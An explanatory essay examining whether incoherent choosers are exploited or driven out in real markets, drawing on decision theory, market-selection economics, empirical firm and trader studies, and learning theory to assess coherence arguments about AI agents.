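# Are incoherent choosers exploited or driven out of real markets? The evidence, and what it implies for AI agents

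## What does it mean for an incoherent chooser to be exploited or driven out?

Expected utility theory is the standard theory in economics and philosophy of how to choose when results are uncertain. An agent (a person, a firm or a machine) that follows it gives each possible outcome a utility, which is a number for how much the agent wants it. The agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability, adds up the products for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. If utility were the same as money in pounds, a bet on a fair coin that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails would be worth £3. Usually it isn't the same, since a second million changes a life less than the first. An agent is coherent if its preferences obey the axioms behind this theory and its beliefs obey the laws of probability.

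In *AGI-08 Talk*, given at a conference workshop in March 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009) made the well-known argument that an agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility, or it risks losing resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. Other agents have a reason to look for such flaws and take money from them, he argued, so economic life pushes everyone towards rationality, much as natural selection does. But rivals only put pressure on the flaws they are currently exploiting. Omohundro thought an AI that could rewrite itself would go further and remove every flaw it could find and had the resources to fix.

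Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a more guarded claim in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but argues that if humans cannot see a powerful machine defeating its own purposes, expected utility is the best default guess about how its behaviour will look to them. *Coherence theorems*, an entry on Arbital, the wiki for which he wrote that essay, adds that humans should expect not to see such self-defeat, because whatever process made the AI so capable will already have removed its self-defeating habits.

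Put plainly, the claim about AI runs as follows. An agent that does not act as if it maximised expected utility can be led into a sure loss. Capable AI agents will avoid sure losses. So capable AI agents will be coherent. (The philosopher Adam Bales rejects a version of this argument; Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets it out premise by premise.)

Philosophers mostly use arguments that incoherent agents can be exploited to show what rationality requires, whereas writers on AI safety use them to predict what advanced systems will be like. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, stresses this difference in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). The prediction needs empirical support, because a proof that someone could take an incoherent agent's money doesn't show that anyone will. Humans are an obvious population to check. *AI prediction case study 5* proposes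 them as possible counterexamples to Omohundro, since they are plainly not expected utility maximisers and seldom try to become so. A commenter on *Money pumping*, a 2009 forum post, writes that people do abandon the axioms and yet are "only moderately exploited".

### The four axioms

The axioms concern preferences between options, which may be gambles with known probabilities. If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, it acts as if it maximised expected utility.

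- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers some chance of A to the same chance of B, provided that what it gets otherwise is the same in both cases.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when A is likely enough, and will keep B when C is likely enough.

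An agent can have incomplete preferences even though it always has to pick something. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. If she still has no preference after the dollar is added, she has what EJT calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

### Losing money in a circle

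Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar for any swap to something she likes better. She starts with A. A trader offers her C for A and a dollar, then B for C and a dollar, then A for B and a dollar. She accepts each offer and ends up with A again, three dollars poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle. This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the chooser but together leave her with a sure loss.

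Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, traces the example to a 1955 paper and retells it with a dean who charges a new professor $20 for each swap between three job contracts. After three swaps, the professor has paid $60 and is back with the original contract. Preferences like these can arise innocently. Gustafsson imagines a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who takes less sugar whenever she can't taste the difference. But she can tell one lump from three and likes three better, so her preferences form a circle.

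But circular preferences alone don't make someone exploitable. The chooser in the example loses money because she judges each offer as if it were the last. If she knows that exactly three offers are coming, she can reason backwards. Once she holds B she will pay to get A back, so accepting B means ending up with A and three dollars down. She would rather stop at C, having paid one dollar for something she prefers to A. Gustafsson constructs other pumps that work even on people who plan ahead, and requires that the chooser know the whole set-up beforehand, because losing to someone who knows more than you need not be a sign of irrationality. An actual swindler can exploit people who don't know the set-up, but has to find out what their preferences are.

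Breaches of independence are harder to exploit. Most people offered either $1 million for certain or a 90% chance of $5 million take the certain million. Offered a 50% chance of $1 million or a 45% chance of $5 million, most take the 45% chance. The second choice is the first with a coin toss in front of it, so the two answers together break independence. Yudkowsky turns this into a money pump with a switch that starts on the $1 million option. Before the toss, the chooser pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If she wins the toss, she is now choosing between a certain million and a gamble, and she pays another penny to move it back. She has lost two cents, or one cent if she lost the toss. As *Money pumping* points out, a trader can exploit a circular preference repeatedly, but a breach of independence only once per set-up. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) disputes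 even that, arguing that a chooser who makes a plan before the toss and sticks to it is safe.

The threat is weaker still when preferences violate completeness. The woman with the egg might trade it for the album, and then trade the album for the egg minus a dollar, because she has no firm preference against either swap. But her preferences don't force her to make both trades, and she can protect herself by following EJT's rule of never taking anything worse than an option she has already turned down. For violations of continuity, Gustafsson finds only an almost-money-pump. In Bales's example, an agent pays a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some bad outcome and would pay the same to avoid a 0.01% risk, or any smaller one, which may be unwise but doesn't guarantee a loss.

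Even in theory, not every violation of the axioms of rational choice exposes a chooser to a sure loss. Circular preferences are the strongest case for such a loss, but they can cause one only if the chooser doesn't look ahead or the trader is skilled enough to exploit a chooser who does.

### Losing money whatever the weather

The equivalent of a money pump for beliefs is a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Suppose a bettor pays 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains tomorrow, and another 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it doesn't. Exactly one of the bets will pay, so she spends $1.20 to get $1 whatever the weather. Her prices imply a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain, but the two should add up to 100%. Prices that are too low also expose her to a sure loss. If she were willing to sell each bet for 40 cents, a bookmaker could buy both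 for 80 cents and collect a dollar.

Betting prices that break the laws of probability always allow a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss, and prices that obey those laws never do, provided the laws and the permitted bets are specified carefully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* covers both results and explains how little they imply about whether anyone will actually lose money. The loss is real only if somebody places the bets and settles them. A clever bookmaker may never turn up, the bettor can decline to bet, and a bookmaker who took the opposite side of every bet would give her a sure gain.

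None of this affects Armendt's (1993) defence of the argument in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, which treats the bookmaker as a dramatic device. The bettor's fault is that she puts two different prices on what is really the same thing, and her loss only illustrates that fault. This is a reasonable case for the laws of probability as a standard for belief, but it doesn't support the prediction that markets will remove people who fall short of the standard, because that prediction requires the bookmaker to exist.

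### What can be wrong with a chooser

Armendt's bookmaker knows the bettor's odds but has no information about the world that she lacks. Incoherence is distinctive because someone can exploit it without such an advantage. For example, if her odds on the weather are incoherent, a bookmaker who has never seen a forecast can make money from them.

A person can also hold false beliefs that are coherent. Imagine a second bettor who puts the chance of rain at 90% and the chance of no rain at 10%, on a day when the true chance of rain is 50%. Her probabilities add up to 100%, so nobody can make a Dutch book against her. But if she pays 90 cents for the bet on rain, she gains 10 cents half the time and loses 90 cents half the time, for an average loss of 40 cents. To profit from her on purpose, a counterparty has to know more about the weather than she does, and may still lose on the day. The incoherent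 bettor, at 60% and 60%, was closer to the truth on both counts, and her two bets together cost her only 20 cents, so being wrong can cost more than being incoherent.

People also misunderstand what they are buying, or what they will do later. A customer opens a free bank account, assumes that she will never overdraw, and pays four $30 overdraft fees in the first year. Her preferences may be coherent, but she was mistaken about the contract or about her own behavior. This could be classed with false beliefs, but the counterparty is in a different position because the bank wrote the contract, set the fee, and has seen thousands of customers like her. Such mistakes also have some overlap with incoherence, since a person who resolves every Monday to save and spends the money every Friday may have preferences that conflict over time.

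EJT notes that people can lose money because they did not know which trades were coming, or could not think them through, without having any defect in their preferences. An account statement could show the same loss whether the cause was a circular preference, a bad forecast or an unread clause, so each cause requires different evidence.

### What can happen to a chooser

The word "exploited" is also too broad. Omohundro applies it to any loss of resources that brings the agent no compensating benefit by its own values. In the first example in the talk, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis drives in circles, wasting time and energy, and no one else gains. It is clearer to keep "exploitation" for cases where a counterparty gains from a flaw in how someone chooses and leaves that person worse off by their own standard, as with the dean and the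 three contracts.

An incoherent chooser can lose far more through waste than a swindler would take. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible, and whose options include a $1,000,000 liver transplant that saves one life and a $100,000 dialysis machine that saves three. An administrator who pays for the transplant and then has no money for the machine lets two more people die than necessary. No rival profits from this mistake, so no rival has an incentive to discover it.

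A chooser can be driven out without being exploited. According to the market selection hypothesis in economics, competition shifts wealth or market share to those who act as if rational, until the others no longer matter. The others need not lose money in absolute terms. Suppose two investors start with equal wealth and reinvest everything, one earning 5% a year and the other 2%. After a century the slower one is about seven times richer than at the start, but her share of their combined wealth has fallen from half to about 5%. She has nearly vanished in the economists' sense, although nobody has used a money pump on her. By contrast, a professor who hands the dean $60 every month out of a steady salary is exploited for a whole career but never goes broke.

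An incoherent chooser may also learn to correct its preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists four conditions for this: the agent must be able to detect the flaw, the realistic chance of loss must be large enough to bother with, the prospect of loss must motivate the agent to change, and the agent must be able to alter its own preferences. Someone who loses three dollars a year to a circular preference may never notice the flaw, or may lose too little to bother fixing it.

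Most of the evidence from real markets concerns false beliefs and misunderstood products. Brokerage records and bank fees show how much people lost, but rarely whether their preferences were circular. If investors with bad forecasts lose their share of wealth, we learn that false beliefs can drive people out of a market. A bank that profits from overdrafts its customers did not expect is evidence that misunderstanding can be exploited. Either finding may be solid and still be little evidence of how an incoherent chooser would fare, so it matters which fault each study measured and what happened to the people who had it.

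## Does competition remove firms that fail to maximise profit?

Economists first made the selection argument about firms. Textbook theory assumes that a firm chooses the prices and output that bring it the most profit, although few managers could draw the cost and demand curves needed to find them. Economists can still keep the assumption if competition drives firms that fail to maximise profit out of business. This is the original market selection hypothesis, and economists proposed weaker and stronger versions of it in the early 1950s.

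### Alchian, Enke and Friedman

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that a firm survives if it makes a profit, however it came to make one. It only has to do better than its actual rivals. He compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf".

Luck plays a large part in Alchian's account. Suppose thousands of travellers leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might call them far-sighted. Surviving for a long time doesn't prove skill either. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss has won as many tosses as the other. After ten years, about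 a hundred pairs would still be playing.

Stephen Enke went further in 1951. He argued that where firms really compete, only those that have come close to the best possible position, through luck or skill, will last (quoted in Blume and Easley, 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*). Economists could then predict an industry's behaviour as if every firm in it knew how to maximise its profit. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a firm prospers and expands when it happens to behave as a rational and well-informed maximiser would, and otherwise loses resources until only outside money can keep it going. He concluded that natural selection among firms largely justifies the assumption that they maximise profit.

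Alchian's claim is much weaker than Friedman's. If every bakery in a town wastes a fifth of its flour, Alchian's argument allows all of them to survive indefinitely, whereas an economist who follows Friedman will assume that nobody wastes any. Friedman's conclusion requires a bakery that wastes nothing and grows large enough to hurt the rest. Alchian knew that perfect competition would eliminate wasteful firms, but he called it "a very implausible assumption". He thought economists could predict the direction of change. For example, if wages rise, firms that use less labour will become more common, even if no manager changes anything. Mainstream economists nonetheless cherish his article as a defence of profit maximisation, according to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of his early thinking.

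The prediction that markets will make AI agents coherent depends on something like Friedman's version of the argument. Under Alchian's version, competition won't remove an incoherent agent as long as its rivals are no better.

### How a firm goes under

Suppose two bakeries sell the same bread, but one makes a loaf for £2.00 and the other, through bad habits, for £2.20. At a price of £2.50 both make money, and the careless bakery could carry on for decades. Competition closes it only if the efficient bakery puts its profit into more ovens and the extra bread pushes the price down, say to £2.10. The careless bakery then loses 10p on every loaf and covers the loss from past profits it has kept. Once those run out, it shuts unless a lender or new investor puts up the money. It stays open if the efficient bakery never expands or if somebody keeps lending to it.

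Sidney Winter, and later Richard Nelson and Winter in a 1982 book, worked out the retained-earnings part of the argument. Firms that maximise profit have the most to reinvest, so they grow fastest and come to dominate the industry. But as Blume and Easley point out, Nelson and Winter's model holds prices fixed and gives every firm the same technology. Under those assumptions, one way of running a firm is always best, which makes it easy for competition to select the firms that use it.

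Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, added chance and got the opposite of Friedman's result. In their model a firm's earnings vary at random, its owner decides how much to withdraw, and the firm fails when its capital reaches zero. Maximising profit means maximising the expected total of all future withdrawals, with later ones counting for less. An owner who does this withdraws all capital above a certain level, because beyond that point an extra pound is worth more to her withdrawn than left in the firm. Since the firm's capital never grows past that level, a run of losses is certain to use it up eventually, and the expected time until this happens is finite.

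A more cautious owner can keep a firm going for ever. Suppose that average earnings are m a year with variance s, that the owner takes out a steady amount w, which is less than m, and that the firm starts with capital y. The chance that it never fails is

1 − e^(−2(m − w)y/s).

A firm that starts with £50 million and earns £10 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of £10 million, has about an 86% chance of never failing if its owner takes out £8 million a year, and over 99% if she takes out £5 million. Dutta and Radner show that investors will also fund some cautious firms, as long as the firms are productive enough to earn more than the going return. If new firms keep arriving, the share of profit maximisers among the survivors shrinks towards zero. Takeovers might rein in owners who hoard cash, as Dutta and Radner acknowledge, though a takeover also costs money.

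The owner whose firm fails hasn't made a mistake, because she wanted money out of the firm and got as much as she could expect. She and the cautious owner may both be coherent, but the cautious owner cares more about the firm's survival. This kind of selection depends on what owners want, so it would remove firms even if every owner obeyed the axioms.

Blume and Easley's model in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002) has no randomness, but prices change. Among firms with the same technology and equally patient owners, those that maximise profit drive out those that persistently fail to. When firms' technologies differ, this result can fail. Suppose people want two goods in nearly fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and firm 1 makes mostly the first good while firm 2 makes mostly the second. After a profitable year, firm 1 expands and produces so much of its good that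 the price collapses and it makes a large loss. Firm 2 then expands too far in turn, and the cycle may never settle down.

Blume and Easley then add firms 3 and 4, which make a more even mix of the goods but waste some of their input. From one unit of input, firm 4 makes 0.3 units of the first good and 0.7 of the second, whereas firms 1 and 2 could split the same unit and make 0.3 and about 0.76. In the simulations, if the two goods are complementary enough, only the wasteful firms survive, probably because price swings hurt them less. A new firm with firm 1's technology then loses its money even if it starts with a third of all the capital.

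This is a proof that something can happen, and I wouldn't expect it often.

The wasteful pair's survival here depends on consumers who will hardly swap one good for the other at any price, and on owners who can invest only in their own firm. If firms 1 and 2 merged, the wasteful pair would be driven out. When outsiders can invest, those who forecast correctly would never fund a wasteful firm, but those who forecast badly can keep one alive, so its survival depends on whether they lose their wealth in the markets.

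### What happens in real industries

Firms in the same industry differ widely in productivity, which they would not if selection were fast and strict. Chad Syverson's 2011 survey *What Determines Productivity?* reports that within narrowly defined US manufacturing industries, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same measured inputs as a plant at the 10th. Some of that gap reflects unmeasured differences in quality and equipment. Less productive plants are more likely to close, so selection does operate, but much inefficiency remains at any one time.

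A randomised trial in India shows how much of such a gap can come from bad management. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in *Does Management Matter?* (2013), gave free consulting to randomly chosen plants of large textile firms and compared them with control plants. The consultants recommended ordinary practices such as recording defects, tracking stock and maintaining machines on a schedule. Productivity in the treated plants rose by 17% in the first year. Many owners had not known of these practices or had not believed they would be profitable.

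As with the bakeries, better-run rivals had not expanded enough to drive these mills out of business. Owners were reluctant to trust anyone outside the family with a plant, so the number of male relatives limited how far a firm could grow. Tariffs also kept out foreign cloth.

Large, professionally run American retailers have a costly habit too. Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow's *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (2019) uses sales records to show that most food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same prices in all their stores, although customers are much more sensitive to price in some places than in others. They estimate that the median chain gives up $16 million of profit a year compared with what it could earn at the best prices. Since most chains do the same, none falls behind the others because of it, as Alchian's race would lead us to expect.

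Texas electricity auctions allow a more direct test, because researchers can calculate each company's most profitable bids. In these auctions, power companies state how much extra electricity they will supply at each price. Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, used cost data to calculate the most profitable bids and compared them with the companies' real bids on weekday evenings between September 2001 and January 2003. Companies with a lot at stake bid close to the most profitable level. Smaller ones asked such high prices for extra power that they often sold little, even when selling more would have been profitable. These errors wasted more resources than the large companies' deliberate use of their market power.

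In an earlier version of their paper, *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Restructured Electricity Markets*, Hortaçsu and Puller noted that they could not explain the small companies' bids by collusion, transmission limits or the cost of adjusting output. They think the most likely reason is that a good trading operation has fixed costs, which a small company may not recover. The small companies improved by about 10% a year, but through learning rather than selection. There was little to force any bidder out, because the auctions handled only 2–5% of the state's electricity and some bidders were city-owned utilities. *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues, 2019) also found that companies in the Texas market departed from ideal bidding in very different ways, and that this raised the cost of producing power. Research cited by Kasberger and Woodward (2025)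 found that bidding in Britain fitted the theory three to four years after deregulation.

The best case for Friedman comes from local telephone service in the United States. A 1996 law opened the market to competition, and many of the new companies entered the same towns. Goldfarb and Xiao (2011), in *Who Thinks about the Competition?*, found that more experienced and better-educated managers tended to choose towns with fewer competitors. Goldfarb and Xiao used these choices to estimate how many steps ahead each manager was thinking. A manager at the lowest level ignores rivals, one at the next level assumes that all rivals are at the lowest, and so on.

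In a 2010 draft of the study, which covers 234 mid-sized markets, only 42% of the companies licensed to enter these markets in 1998 were still independent in 2002. Companies whose managers had scored higher were more likely to stay in business, and had higher revenue if they did. Average measured ability was much higher in 2002 than in 1998, after a wave of failures in 2001.

Four years is quick, but some of the rise in ability may have come from survivors who learned, and able managers may have joined companies that already had better prospects. New companies also have little past profit to draw on, so a bad decision can close them sooner than it would close an old supermarket chain. Selection seems to be fastest where firms are new and a single mistake puts most of their capital at risk. An established firm can keep making expensive mistakes for years if it has financial reserves or its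 rivals make the same mistakes.

### Were the mistakes incoherent?

Hardly any of these mistakes clearly count as incoherence. The Indian mill owners were mostly wrong about the facts, or had never heard of the practices that would have helped them. The telephone managers misjudged their rivals. In Goldfarb and Xiao's model, each manager believes that everyone else thinks less far ahead. These beliefs can't all be true, but each manager's own probabilities may still add up to 100%.

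The Texas bids are harder to classify. A small company that decides against paying for a trading desk may be maximising its profit once the cost of the desk is included. If it instead failed to work out the best bid, it needn't have had conflicting preferences. People in the retail industry gave DellaVigna and Gentzkow similarly varied explanations for uniform pricing, including managerial inertia and concern for the brand. A chain that accepts lower profit to protect its brand is making a trade-off that the axioms allow.

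None of these studies looked for circular preferences. To find one, a researcher would have to see a firm choose A over B, B over C and C over A while its circumstances stayed the same. Firms may well have such preferences, since a board that decides by majority vote can have them even if every director's own preferences are coherent. But if mills could survive for years without practices that raised productivity by 17%, a circular preference that no one exploits is unlikely to put a firm out of business.

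## When do asset markets take wealth from traders with wrong beliefs?

Investors who forecast badly can keep a badly run firm alive, but the economist Paul Cootner argued in 1964 that such investors would lose their influence. If some traders consistently forecast share prices better than the rest, they would grow richer and their forecasts would affect prices more, moving prices closer to true values. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), Blume and Easley wrote that economists had long believed something like this "without any apparent justification". The two had published a model to test the idea in 1992.

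### A market in bets

In Blume and Easley's 1992 model, one state from a fixed list occurs in each round. For each state, traders can buy a claim that pays £1 if that state occurs and nothing if it doesn't. Economists call these markets complete because a trader can bet for or against anything that might happen.

Each trader splits her invested wealth among the claims, and everyone's money sets the prices, as in a racecourse betting pool. If the traders' total wealth is £1, the price of a claim is the average fraction that traders put on it, weighted by their wealth, so rich traders move prices more than poor ones. Once the state is known, the traders who bet on it share the whole pool and invest their winnings in the next round.

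Suppose one trader puts a fraction a(s) of her wealth on state s, a second trader puts b(s) on it, and a claim that pays 1 if s occurs costs p(s). If s occurs, the first trader's wealth changes by a factor of a(s)/p(s) and the second's by b(s)/p(s). The price cancels when we divide the first factor by the second, so the ratio of their wealth changes by a factor of a(s)/b(s), and we can compare the two traders without knowing what anyone else is doing.

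Logarithms turn this repeated multiplication into addition. If state s has the same probability q(s) in every round, whatever happened before, then the log of the wealth ratio rises on average by

Σ q(s) log[a(s)/b(s)]

per round, where the sum runs over all the states. Over a long run, the law of large numbers brings the actual average change close to this figure. What it depends on becomes clearer if we compare each trader with the truth. The relative entropy of the first trader's bets is

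I(a) = Σ q(s) log[q(s)/a(s)].

I(a) measures how far trader a's bets lie from the true probabilities. It is zero if they match exactly and positive otherwise. If traders a and b save the same share of their wealth, the log of the ratio of a's wealth to b's has drift I(b) − I(a), so the trader whose bets lie further from the truth sees her share of total wealth shrink towards zero.

### A coin that lands heads 60% of the time

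Ada knows a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and puts 60% of her money on heads and 40% on tails. Ben thinks the coin is fair and splits his money evenly. They start with £50 each, so together they bet £55 on heads and £45 on tails. If the coin lands heads, they divide the £100 in proportion to their heads bets of £30 and £25, which leaves Ada with £54.55 and Ben with £45.45. If it lands tails, Ada has £44.44 and Ben has £55.56. Heads multiplies the ratio of Ada's wealth to Ben's by 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.8.

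The average change in the log of the ratio is 0.6 × log 1.2 + 0.4 × log 0.8, or about 0.020 per round in natural logs. This equals Ben's relative entropy, since Ada's is zero. At this rate, Ada's wealth relative to Ben's doubles about every 34 rounds and reaches about 7.5 to 1 after 100. By then the price of a claim on heads has risen from 55p to almost 59p.

Luck can keep Ben ahead for a while. After 100 tosses, he is still ahead if 55 or fewer were heads, which happens about 18% of the time. After 1,000 tosses, the chance that he is ahead is below one in a thousand.

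Small errors cost very little. Relative entropy grows roughly with the square of the error, so a trader who bets on 59%, instead of Ben's 50%, has a tenth of Ben's error and falls behind Ada about a hundred times more slowly. Ada would need around 3,300 rounds to double her wealth relative to this trader's. At one round per trading day, that would take 13 years, compared with seven weeks for Ben.

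As in Alchian's race, a trader only has to beat the actual competition. If Ada leaves and a newcomer arrives who bets 75% on heads, Ben will take nearly all the newcomer's money, because the newcomer's relative entropy, about 0.054, is larger than Ben's. The price of heads then settles at 50p, which is wrong. If the newcomer instead bet about 69.5% on heads, his error would be as costly as Ben's. Neither would be driven out, and the price would keep moving between their two beliefs forever as each had runs of luck.

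Blume and Easley point out that wealth shares in this market change by the same formula as the probabilities of someone who follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs given new evidence. Suppose an observer at first thinks Ada and Ben are equally likely to be right about the coin. After each toss, her probability that Ada is right equals Ada's share of the wealth, and her forecast for the next toss equals the market price.

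### Why accuracy was not enough in the 1992 model

Ada's way of betting doesn't maximise her expected wealth. Blume (2011), in *Wealth Dynamics in Competitive Markets*, explains the difference with a gamble that doubles the stake with probability 2/3 and loses it with probability 1/3, repeated daily for 50 days. To maximise expected wealth, the gambler should stake everything every day. Her expected final wealth is then about 1.8 million times what she started with, but she ends up with nothing unless she wins all 50 bets, and the chance of that is less than two in a billion. If she stakes a third of her wealth each day instead, she typically ends up with about 17 times her starting wealth.

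Staking a third follows the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected growth rate of wealth. In a market with a claim on every state, the rule means splitting your money in proportion to your beliefs, as Ada does. A trader whose utility is the logarithm of what she consumes chooses to bet this way.

In the 1992 model, traders benefit from accurate beliefs only if they bet like this. Suppose Ada knew the true odds but liked risk, and always put 75% of her money on heads. Ben would drive her out, even though he is wrong about the coin. Blume and Easley found that traders who maximise expected utility with correct beliefs can lose everything to traders whose rules no such maximiser would follow. But the model fixes each trader's saving in advance, and someone who sees unusually good odds might want to save more to take advantage of them.

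### When traders choose how much to save

In *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, Sandroni (2000) modeled traders who decide how much to save as well as how to bet. He found that among equally patient traders, those who make accurate predictions end up with the wealth and the others are driven out. In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) extended this result to complete markets in general, provided total resources stay within fixed limits.

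The theorem assumes that traders live for ever and maximise expected utility according to their own beliefs. Each values consumption in the next round at a fraction β of consumption now, so a higher β means more patience. Extra consumption is worth less the more a trader already consumes, and its value grows without limit as her consumption approaches zero. The theorem also assumes that no trader assigns zero probability to anything that could happen.

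In a complete market, accurate traders win whatever their attitudes to risk, because traders can bet on their disagreements. For example, Ada is certain that 60% of an endless run of coin tosses will be heads, and Ben is certain that half will be. Each thinks the other's outcome has no chance of happening. Ben therefore gives Ada the wealth he would have if 60% were heads, in exchange for more wealth if half are. When 60% turn out to be heads, Ada has the wealth that Ben traded away.

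The algebra adds patience to this story. Traders will keep trading until neither can gain from another exchange. For traders A and B, this means that after any history of t rounds,

u′(A)/u′(B) = constant × (β(B)/β(A))^t × P(B)/P(A).

Here u′ is a trader's marginal utility, or how much she would value a little more consumption, and P is the probability that she gave to this history at the start. If B gave it a higher probability than A did, B arranged to consume more in it. When the rounds are independent, taking logs and dividing by t shows that the log of the left-hand side grows at an average rate of s(B) − s(A), where each trader's survival index is

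s = log β − I,

the log of her patience minus the relative entropy of her beliefs.

If A has the lower index, the ratio of A's marginal utility to B's grows without limit. Total resources are limited, so B's consumption is too, and B's marginal utility can't fall to zero. A's marginal utility must therefore grow without limit, which happens only if A's consumption shrinks to zero. Risk attitudes don't change this result. They affect how fast marginal utility rises as consumption falls, but for every trader the theorem covers, it becomes infinite only at zero consumption. If total resources aren't limited, this argument can fail, and risk attitudes can then decide who survives.

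Because the index includes patience, a trader can make up for wrong beliefs by saving more. Ben would outlast Ada if his β were just over 2% higher than hers, and the price of heads would then settle at his 50p.

Ben loses because he is wrong about a coin, not because he is incoherent. The theorem assumes that all the traders, including him, obey the axioms.

### Traders who learn

Ben could have learned about the coin from a thousand tosses. A trader who learns by Bayes' rule starts with a set of possible models of the coin and a prior, which is a probability for each model. After each toss, she multiplies each model's probability by the probability of the result under that model, then rescales the products so that they add up to 100%. If the true model has positive probability at the start, her beliefs will nearly always end up close to it.

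A coherent trader need not learn the truth. A trader who is certain that the coin is fair, and still thinks so after 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, is following Bayes' rule. Blume and Easley show that any sequence of forecasts, however odd, follows from some prior. Survival depends on whether a trader's prior rules out the truth. Among equally patient traders, Bayesians whose priors don't rule out the truth survive, and they drive out traders who never learn it.

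A trader who learns the truth can still vanish if she learns it more slowly than others. Suppose two traders bet on a wheel that stops on red, green or blue. One knows that green and blue are equally likely, and has to estimate only the chance of red. The other has to estimate two numbers. Both eventually get them right, but the second loses more through her mistakes while she learns. With logarithmic utility, her wealth relative to the first trader's shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. After a hundred times as many rounds, her relative wealth is about a tenth of what it was, and she eventually vanishes although her forecasts have become almost perfect.

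The first trader has an advantage because she already knew something about the wheel. The theory doesn't explain how she learned it, or why anyone's prior should include the exact truth.

### Survival and regret

Computer scientists who design learning algorithms often avoid priors. They judge an algorithm by its regret, which is how far it has fallen behind the fixed strategy that would have done best. In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) put such algorithms into the 1992 market alongside Bayesian traders, where both try to maximise the growth of their wealth.

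In this market, a trader's regret after T rounds is the log of the wealth she would have had with the best fixed split of her money in hindsight, minus the log of her actual wealth. If 100 tosses produce exactly 60 heads, the best split was 60/40, so Ada's regret is zero and Ben's is about 2.0. With 58 heads, Ada would have done slightly better with 58/42, so even someone who knows the true odds usually has some regret. For a coin, that person's regret averages about 0.5 after many tosses and doesn't keep growing.

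Regret translates directly into wealth. The hindsight benchmark is the same for everyone, so it cancels when we compare two traders:

log(wealth of A / wealth of B) = regret of B − regret of A + a constant,

where the constant depends on their starting wealth. A trader therefore survives only if her regret stays within some fixed amount of every rival's. If the gap keeps growing, however slowly, she vanishes.

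This is a harsh standard for algorithm designers. An algorithm counts as "no-regret" if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that its average regret per round goes to zero. Good ones have regret that grows only like log T. But if a rival's regret stays constant, such an algorithm's wealth relative to the rival's shrinks like 1/T, so after ten times as many rounds it is about a tenth as large. Even if both have regret that grows like log T, the wealth share of the one with the larger multiple goes to zero.

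An exact Bayesian with a finite list of models that includes the truth is a rival of this kind. Easley and colleagues prove this by showing that her wealth always equals a weighted average of what she would have had by betting on each of her models from the start, with her prior probabilities as the weights. If she gave three models equal probability and one of them is correct, she always has at least a third of the wealth she would have had by betting on the true odds all along, so her regret is never more than log 3 (about 1.1) above that of someone who knew the odds. An algorithm with growing regret will fall further behind than that.

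The Bayesian's success here owes a lot to her short list of possible biases. A Bayesian who starts by spreading her probability evenly over every possible bias of the coin has regret that grows like log T, and she too vanishes against the Bayesian with the short list. Her bets are identical to those of a well-known no-regret algorithm.

### Bayesians who are slightly wrong

If the truth is missing from the Bayesian's list, she becomes more and more confident in whichever model comes closest to it. From then on she falls behind by a fixed amount per round on average, as Ben does. Any no-regret algorithm will eventually drive her out of the market, however small her error.

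Easley and colleagues simulated this over a million rounds with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The Bayesian considered chances of heads of 80%, 90% and 30%, while a no-regret learner chose among 70%, 90% and 30%. In the second half, the no-regret learner had almost all the wealth almost all the time. But the Bayesian quickly settled on 80%, and she held at least half the wealth for about half of the first 10,000 rounds.

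With a smaller error, selection can take a very long time. By their method of calculation, a Bayesian who has settled on 59% for Ada's coin would typically keep more than half the wealth for over 20 million rounds against a no-regret rival whose regret grows like the square root of T, a common guarantee. That is some 90,000 years of daily trading but only about nine months for an algorithm that trades once a second around the clock, so how much selection matters here depends on how often the traders trade.

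The other kind of slightly faulty Bayesian has the truth on her list but applies Bayes' rule imprecisely. In each round, she randomly gives new evidence slightly too much weight and her old beliefs slightly too little, or the reverse. These errors average zero, but they compound, so her old beliefs lose weight over time. If she underweights them by 10% in one round and overweights them by 10% in the next, they keep only 0.9 × 1.1 = 99% of their proper weight. After 1,000 rounds, the evidence from the first few rounds typically counts for less than 1% of what it should. Her beliefs never settle, her regret keeps growing in proportion to time, and any learner that converges on the truth will drive her out.

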